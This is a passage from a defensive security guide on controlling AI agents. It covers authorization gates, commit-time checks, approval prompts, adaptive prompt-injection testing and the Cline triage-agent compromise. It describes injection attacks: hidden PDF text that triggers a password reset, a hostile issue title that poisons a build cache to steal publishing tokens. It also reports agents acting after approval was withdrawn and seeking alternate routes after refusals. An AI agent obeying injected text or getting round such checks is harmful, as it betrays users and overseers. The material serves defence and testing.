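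The attacker can't change code, publish the library or search private repositories, because no credential in the job permits it. They can still choose a wrong label and write the draft reply. A reply posted under the project's name could lead users to install malicious code presented as a fix. The broker and sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the workflow is meant to post replies.

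## Checking each consequential action before it happens

An agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email. Its token is valid and covers sending, so the request passes the mail server's authorization check. A narrower token allows fewer such mistakes but can't prevent them all.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the document leads the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and start a password reset. Every credential is narrowly scoped and short-lived, and every call passes validation, but the user didn't ask for either action.

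To catch this, a check outside the model needs more information than the token contains. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March report to the company's auditor. The check can look at the operation (sending an email), its arguments (the recipient and the attachment), the source of each argument, and the user's task. An address from the user's message or the company directory is acceptable, but one that appears only on a web page the agent has just read is a reason to refuse to send the email.

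Kale suggests that ordinary software, rather than the model, should record a signed summary of the user's request and the operation it calls for. A tool would then refuse any other operation. This would stop the password reset, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the report to an attacker, because the summary doesn't cover the recipient.

### AgentCap's gate

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gate between an agent and its MCP tools that also checks arguments. The agent proposes a tool call and states an intent, such as paying a bill. The gate issues a token for the call only if all of these conditions hold:

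1. The gate hasn't already cut the agent off for suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, don't come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy permits this tool for the stated intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first, such as checking the balance.
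7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

The model supplies the stated intent, so the intent is not evidence that the action is legitimate. Checking it only restricts each tool to a list of purposes. The check on arguments does more to stop an attacker. AgentCap records which values came from the user's request or other trusted fields, and which came from free text such as a note on a transaction. It rejects a recipient named only in the note but accepts one the user also named.

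The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refusal or other suspicious outcome multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three suspicious outcomes in a row bring the score to 0.274, and the gate then withdraws all the agent's authority. These settings can also penalize an agent for a mistaken refusal. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so one such refusal would drop the agent to 0.56, and it would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again.

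Suresh and Gao tested the gate on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the attack collections that Muruaga also used.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | User tasks completed under attack, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
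| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

When nobody was attacking, the gate reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. It added negligible delay, with every measured step taking under 0.2 milliseconds.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were only meant to produce a misleading written answer, which a gate on tools can't prevent. The others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Each test used the same policy for both models, so those gaps were still open when no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, and a different attack might exploit them.

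Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They wrote the policies before the runs, but they worked from the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and tasks. Few teams have such a complete account of what their users will ask for. The gate can only check calls that pass through it. An agent with a shell and a token it can read could contact the service directly, so the gate needs the broker and sandbox described earlier.

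### When permission changes before the action

The result of a check can be out of date by the time the tool acts. Suppose an owner approves a software release, then withdraws approval while the agent is preparing the release. The files haven't changed, so a service that checks only the files will still publish them.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks permission at the moment it makes an effect permanent. The paper collects 17 published advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, a user approved a command on one machine and the product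 accepted that approval on another. One of the 12 appears to be Plugin4Shell in Claude Code. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

Under commit-time authorisation, the service makes a change only if a single approval meets every condition. The approval must still be in force and must name the exact operation, target and content. The facts it was based on must still be true, any required earlier steps must be complete, and the part of the workflow using it must not have been cancelled. The service checks these conditions and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can alter them in between.

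Requiring a single approval to be both live and for the current version prevents a subtle error. Suppose someone approves an edit to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second person approves the edit for that version but then withdraws the approval. If a service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, both checks will pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

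Santos-Grueiro tested how agents behave when permission changes during a task. Five models each worked through 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many tasks each model then completed without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
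|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents could not discover some of the changes, so the first column partly measures the set-up. The last column is more worrying, because a status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even an agent that always queries the tool can receive its answer just before the owner withdraws.

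When the service itself checked at commit, no unauthorised change went through, but this was inevitable because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Sonnet and Fable published all 12 releases whose approval had lapsed when the service checked only the files, and none when it also checked the approval. After 11 of the 12 refusals, they published to a staging area instead, which the instructions separately allowed.

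LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has a component that pauses for human approval but doesn't recheck outside facts before it runs the approved call. In tests where those facts changed during the pause, all 28 writes went through without authority. In matching runs, an added check at commit time refused all 28 writes.

Compared with a simpler program that made the same checks, the prototype added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. This difference doesn't include all the time that checking adds. Approved changes can also fail in busy systems. When 16 workers prepared changes to the same item, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals obsolete.

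The guarantee depends on a complete policy, honest approval services and a service that every protected change must pass through. If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, the first issues a single-use reservation, which stays valid until it expires even if the owner withdraws approval. An outside provider may be unable to check approvals at all. A team using one can recheck approvals just before the call, but in the tests a recheck still missed withdrawals made immediately after it.

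### Permission to pay and authority to commit

These checks enforce existing permissions, but some actions need a decision that nobody has made yet. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent's subscription renewal needs such a decision even though it satisfies every payment rule.

Permission to make payments lets the agent pay what the company already owes, but the agent needs separate authority to renew the subscription because renewal creates a new obligation. The gate can enforce this by checking that each payment matches an existing invoice and purchase order. Routine invoices then go through without interruption, and the renewal goes to someone authorized to sign contracts for the company. An accounts clerk who supervises the agent may not have that authority, in which case the clerk's approval wouldn't be enough.

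OpenAI recommends treating changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions as consequential. For each, a team should define the enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover. The type of action is only a rough guide to the risk, since deleting a file is minor if it has a backup but may be disastrous if it is the only copy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they consider whether they can undo an action, and it suggests that permission prompts should show whether they can.

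### What the person needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports of agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved a prompt that showed a command without its effect. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

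Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a better approval prompt might achieve. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the approval prompt looks harmless unless it shows where the file's contents came from.

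Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
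| The same facts, with a linked summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of the summary over the plain log is less certain, since the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the requests they should have refused. People at work might be less alert than these volunteers, since they would see far fewer violations.

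A good prompt states the user's original limits, the exact action, its target and content, the origin of any data it sends, and whether the action is reversible. These facts should come from a trusted log, because a compromised agent may describe its action misleadingly.

The approval should apply only to the exact action the person reviewed. The system can store a cryptographic hash of what the person saw and refuse to proceed if the recipient, the content or anything else differs. Kale's advice to separate drafting from committing makes this easier, because the agent prepares a draft and a different tool carries out only the approved draft. An "always allow" button removes this protection from every later action it covers.

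### Repeated prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

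The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it matches how people behave elsewhere. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

Users may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, though they reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

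Rules that users wrote in advance worked less well than checking each action in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The study put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of an agent for a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who set their own rules blocked a share of those seven that was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on each action themselves, and 14.5 points lower than that of a model that reviewed each action. The rule-setters chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

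By these figures, people who approved every action did slightly better than the model, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, so they had less time to tire of them.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with review by a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing within the project, and the second model reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the tools return, so neither can mislead it.

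The review has two stages. A quick filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. Slower reasoning then re-examines whatever the filter blocks, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

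Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's Codex better shows what review can add, since the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review.

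Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons. ITPro reports that other tests in 2026 found approval prompts that misdescribed actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes tests that year in which automatic reviewers misjudged harmful actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

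### Choosing a check

| Check | Likely errors | Cost | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rules | Allow whatever the policy overlooks and refuse unusual but legitimate requests | Work to write and maintain the policy, then under a millisecond per check in AgentCap | Those with exact limits, such as recipients, amounts, targets and required steps |
| Review by a model | Misreads what the user agreed to, and an attacker may mislead it | A model call for each action that the rules don't settle | Frequent, recoverable actions whose risk depends on context |
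| Review by a person | Approves out of habit or without the relevant facts | About 16 to 39 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study, plus the interruption | Rare actions that are hard to undo or create a new commitment |

A team can use rules to block actions that must never happen, a model to check the remaining ambiguous ones, and a person to decide the few with serious consequences. The model may block more actions but should never allow one that a rule has blocked. OpenAI likewise warns against relying only on advisory checks for effects that must not occur automatically.

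Agents often respond to a refusal by looking for another way to take the same action, so further attempts also need a limit. Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When it runs unattended, it ends the process instead.

The triage team can handle labels entirely by rule, since the commenting job accepts only a label from the fixed list. It can also post a reply automatically if the reply consists of standard sentences and links to existing issues. Any other reply waits for a maintainer, who sees the issue's raw text alongside the exact draft, including any links or commands. The approval covers only that draft and that version of the issue, so the maintainer has to review the reply again if the stranger edits the issue in the meantime.

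For a release, the maintainer approves one commit and one package file, and the publishing job checks that its commit and file match the approved ones immediately before the upload. The package registry does not check this approval, so if the maintainer withdraws it after the job's check, the release still goes out.

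## Testing the controls and responding to a compromise

The open-source team has split its triage workflow into separate jobs, moved the keys into a broker and added checks on replies and releases. It now has to test these controls by attacking a copy of the workflow.

### A private copy with fake secrets

The test copy of the workflow needs its own repository, runner, accounts and package name so that a test can't affect real users. The team puts a different fake key, a random string that grants no access, in each place where the real workflow keeps a key. If a fake key turns up in a reply or a network log, the team can tell where it came from. Tests of a token's scope need working tokens, which the team should issue for test accounts that hold nothing of value.

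The test copy should also be private. Khan tested his attack on Cline in a public copy of its repository, and somebody seems to have learned the method there before Cline fixed the flaw.

OpenAI recommends testing normal use as well as plausible ways around each control, and collecting evidence at the point where the control acts. For the triage workflow, the tests could be these:

| What the team tries | What should happen | Where to look |
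|---|---|---|
| Triage an ordinary issue | The search works, and the right label and reply appear | The issue's page |
| From the agent's container, read the broker's files and processes and change the agent's settings | The operating system refuses | The sandbox's log, and a search for the fake keys in everything the job produced |
| Contact an unapproved server from the agent's container, and any server from the container for tests and attachments | No connection arrives | A server that the team controls |
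| Use the reading job's repository token to add a label and to open a private repository | GitHub refuses both | GitHub's response |
| Leave a marker in the cache, the settings and the working folder, then start the release job | The marker doesn't appear in the release job | The release job's files |
| Revoke the workflow's authority while a reply is waiting to be posted | The reply never appears, and the old tokens stop working | The issue's page, and GitHub's response to each old token |

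The team should send the token test straight to GitHub, because a refusal by the broker could hide a token that is too broad.

The revocation test checks whether the team can stop work that one job has already passed to another. By the time a reply is waiting, the reading job has finished and the commenting job has its own token, so revoking the reading job's token doesn't stop the commenting job. The team has to cancel both jobs and should record how long that takes. If the workflow uses sub-agents, the team should run the same test while a sub-agent is halfway through a task. OpenAI warns that tokens can remain valid after the broker that issued them stops issuing new ones.

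The team should repeat the tests whenever the agent gains a tool, more data or more autonomy, or moves to a different environment.

### Testing enforcement without the model

If a test issue contains malicious instructions to reveal a key and no key leaks, the sandbox may have blocked the attempt, or the model may have refused to make it. If the model refused, the team still doesn't know whether the sandbox would have blocked the attempt, and the next model might follow the instructions.

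The team can test the controls separately from the model's behavior by giving the harness a forbidden tool call directly, as JAW does, and checking that a control outside the model blocks it. The team can then run the hostile issues with the real model and count how often the model attempts a forbidden call.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports treating these as different questions. The researchers built an attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds and used it to run more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The experiment covered secrets leaking through a model's responses, but an agent with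 a shell can send data out in other ways. Output scanning can also fail, as Guan showed when he got encoded secrets past Copilot's scanner.

Repeating an enforcement test adds little information, because a file permission that blocks a read once will normally block the same read again. The team learns more by trying to reach the file through a different tool, a symbolic link or another process.

### What zero successes in 100 attempts supports

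Repetition does matter for the model, because it may resist a hostile issue on one run and follow it on the next. Suppose the team makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1%.

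A 3% attack success rate would be too high for a workflow that anyone can start. An attacker who opened 50 issues would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 test attempts are too few to show that.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate, which isn't true of most tests. A hundred rewordings of one trick are not independent, since a model that resists one will probably resist most of the others. The success rate also isn't fixed if the attacker learns from each failure.

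*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a better attacker can make. Its system used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get a model to make one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request.

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios when the attackers were weaker Gemini models with 150 queries per scenario. (Another table in the paper gives 99.1% for one of these pairings.) A tester who stopped there could have calculated an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate. But when Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, its attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 queries per scenario and in 34 with 320. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures don't show how often an attack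 on a complete product would succeed.

Fixed sets of attacks can mislead testers in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-evaluated a defence against which the standard AgentDojo attacks had a reported success rate of 2%. An adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise attacks based only on whether earlier versions had worked. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.

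Five defences in that experiment kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, also withstood the revised attacks. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had let the content determine which action to take. A team should therefore test vague requests as well as precise ones.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker scored zero throughout against most of the configurations tested, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence of robustness. The triage team can check for this problem by first running its attack with the control switched off. If the attack fails there too, it isn't a useful test of the control.

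The team should record which attacker it used, how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker could see after each one. Without those details, readers can't tell whether "no successful attacks" reflects a strong defence or a weak test.

### From an issue to Cline's releases

The February 2026 compromise of Cline shows what can happen when nobody tests the connection between two jobs. Khan's report and Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describe the same route from a public issue to the publishing tokens.

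Anyone with a GitHub account could start Cline's triage agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Its repository token could only read code and write to issues, so the job's access looked fairly narrow.

But the job could also write to the build cache, which stores downloaded libraries so that later jobs run faster. GitHub lets workflows on a repository's main branch share this cache. An attacker who controlled the triage job could replace the genuine libraries with altered ones for the nightly release job to use. The release job would then run the attacker's code in the same environment as its publishing tokens.

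Those tokens were meant for publishing nightly test versions, but they could also publish production releases. Khan explains that the two extension marketplaces Cline used, VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tied each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for the nightly and production versions of its command-line program.

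The marker test in the table above would have revealed the link between the jobs. Khan recommended removing the cache from release jobs, taking away the triage agent's shell, and publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials.

Both accounts indicate that the token was probably stolen this way, though neither includes a record of the theft. Khan found failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with a tampered cache. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public archives of GitHub activity to trace a hostile issue to 28 January. He concluded with high confidence that whoever opened it had copied the method from Khan's public test repository and later published the unauthorised package. However, he relied partly on an AI tool, and the link between the issue and the package is still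 an inference. SafeDep was more cautious about how the token was stolen.

Khan was not testing on Cline itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his statement that he confirmed the prompt injection on a copy.

### The token that Cline missed

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets no substantive reply |
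| 28 January | Someone opens the hostile issue that Bargury later traces |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his report. Cline removes the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and begins replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold valid npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan forwards the message |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
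| 17 February | Someone uses an old npm token to publish an unauthorised version. Cline then revokes the token |

Cline had 39 days to respond to the private report before it was published. Attackers began exploiting a Langflow flaw about 20 hours after its advisory appeared, so an unread security inbox is a serious weakness. Cline has since said it is setting up a disclosure process with response deadlines.

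According to Rizwan, Cline's first rotation correctly replaced the tokens for VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX but deleted the wrong npm token. Cline then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still active. No published evidence confirms the anonymous sender's claim about a working OpenVSX credential.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, an article on a security vendor's site, says that Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February and rotated the credentials again. This conflicts with Cline's messages to Khan. Cline said on 11 February that the rotation was complete and corrected this only after the unauthorised release.

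Cline had also audited its releases by 11 February and found nothing unauthorised, and its later, wider audit supports that finding. But an audit of releases can only show whether someone has already used a token to publish, not whether the token still works. The anonymous message gave Cline a specific reason to check whether the token still worked.

Cline now tests revocation against the credential itself and matches fingerprints, short identifiers that distinguish tokens without revealing them. The triage team should do the same by making a harmless request with each old token and confirming that the service refuses it. The team therefore needs to keep a secure copy of each old token, or at least its fingerprint, until it finishes checking.

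The token probably should not have worked even before the rotation. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token from an approved build workflow. Plate (2026) infers from the package's metadata in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that Cline had not disabled the older method, which used long-lived tokens. A team that adopts short-lived credentials also has to disable its long-lived ones, or a thief can use those. Cline has since made trusted publishing the only way to publish the package.

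### Checking the eight hours and the 4,000 downloads

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that the unauthorised package appeared at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30 am, so the reported duration of eight hours is accurate to within a few minutes.

That figure covers only the period when npm offered the bad package without a warning. The token was exposed for much longer. It remained valid for eight days after Cline tried to replace it, and the thief had probably obtained it around late January or early February.

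StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's report, flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared. An ordinary npm account had published the package, which lacked the signed record that normally linked Cline's packages to their source and build. StepSecurity sells this kind of monitoring, but anyone can confirm in npm's public data that the record is missing.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity. It is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. But the figure counts downloads, so it doesn't support the headline about "4,000 Developer Machines". npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every package file it delivers, including those sent to build servers, mirrors and programs that download packages for analysis. The number of affected developers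 may therefore be well below 4,000, though it could also be higher, because one mirror can supply several machines.

The known harm was small. Rizwan reports that Cline's program was identical to the previous version and the only addition was a step that installed OpenClaw. Plate rated the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the package didn't start its background service, but Likhith considered the payload dangerous because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer once it runs.

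OSV lists the severity as low, while Bargury argues that it is the highest possible. The low rating is reasonable for what the package did, but it would understate the risk from the token, which could have been used to deliver malware to the same users.

### The order of the response

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Cline's experience suggests a more detailed order.

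1. **Stop the runs.** The team disables the trigger and cancels running and queued jobs, including any job that will use their output.
2. **Preserve the logs.** The team copies them before the platform discards the runner or someone deletes the evidence. On Cline's repository, the hostile issue had a new title within about five minutes and later disappeared. Bargury recovered it from a public archive but couldn't recover the attacker's scripts.
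3. **Revoke the credentials and every token derived from them.** This includes credentials in any job that shares a cache or folder with the compromised one. If a thief may already hold a key, one person should revoke it while another copies the logs.
4. **Clear caches and persistent configuration.** The team removes altered settings, hooks and instruction files as well as cached libraries. It must do this before it gives any job a new credential. A release job that still loads a tampered cache could hand the replacement token to the same attacker.
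5. **Rebuild.** The team starts from a fresh runner, a reviewed commit and known versions of the agent and its plugins.
6. **Check downstream effects.** Cline compared its npm packages file by file with the source code and matched its extension releases to authorised builds. It also checked the commits on its main branch. It found no other unauthorised releases or changes.
7. **Restore with less access.** The team reruns its tests before outsiders can start the workflow again. Cline removed its triage agent altogether and said any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell.

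Users need instructions too. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so Cline told people who hadn't wanted it to uninstall it separately.

OpenAI advises teams to name the people who will respond and to write down the conditions for resuming work. It also recommends running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. Software can carry out containment steps that people have approved in advance, but people should decide what to do in serious or ambiguous cases. The triage team could run a drill with its fake publishing token and time how long members take to find the token, revoke it and confirm that it no longer works.

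### Logs that connect a task to its effect

A responder who finds a strange comment or package needs to trace it back to the run that produced it. OpenAI's minimum record covers the task, who started it, the agent, the relevant context and policy, the tool's action and destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed. These details are usually spread across several logs, so each log needs to share an identifier with the next.

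| What the responder needs to know | Where the triage team records it | What connects the records |
|---|---|---|
| Which user started the run | GitHub's event log, with a copy of the issue as it was at that moment | Account, issue number and run number |
| What the agent was doing | The harness's log of the task, the agent's version and its tool calls | Run number and a number for each call |
| Which credential it used | The broker's log of the operation, the destination and whether the broker allowed it | Run number, call number and the token's fingerprint |
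| Who or what approved the action | The logs of the commenting and publishing jobs | Run number and a hash of the approved draft or package |
| What changed | GitHub's and the package registry's records | Comment number, or the package's version and hash |

The jobs should send these records to storage that outlasts the runner and that the agent can't change. Each record should show whether an action was attempted, refused or completed. Otherwise, responders may spend hours investigating an upload that the registry rejected. The logs should contain token fingerprints but never the tokens themselves, and only as much of the agent's context as an investigator will need.

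In Cline's case, npm's record showed which account had published the unauthorised package, but not whether a thief or a maintainer had used the token. The triage team can compare each new package with its own record of approved releases and alert a maintainer if there is no match.
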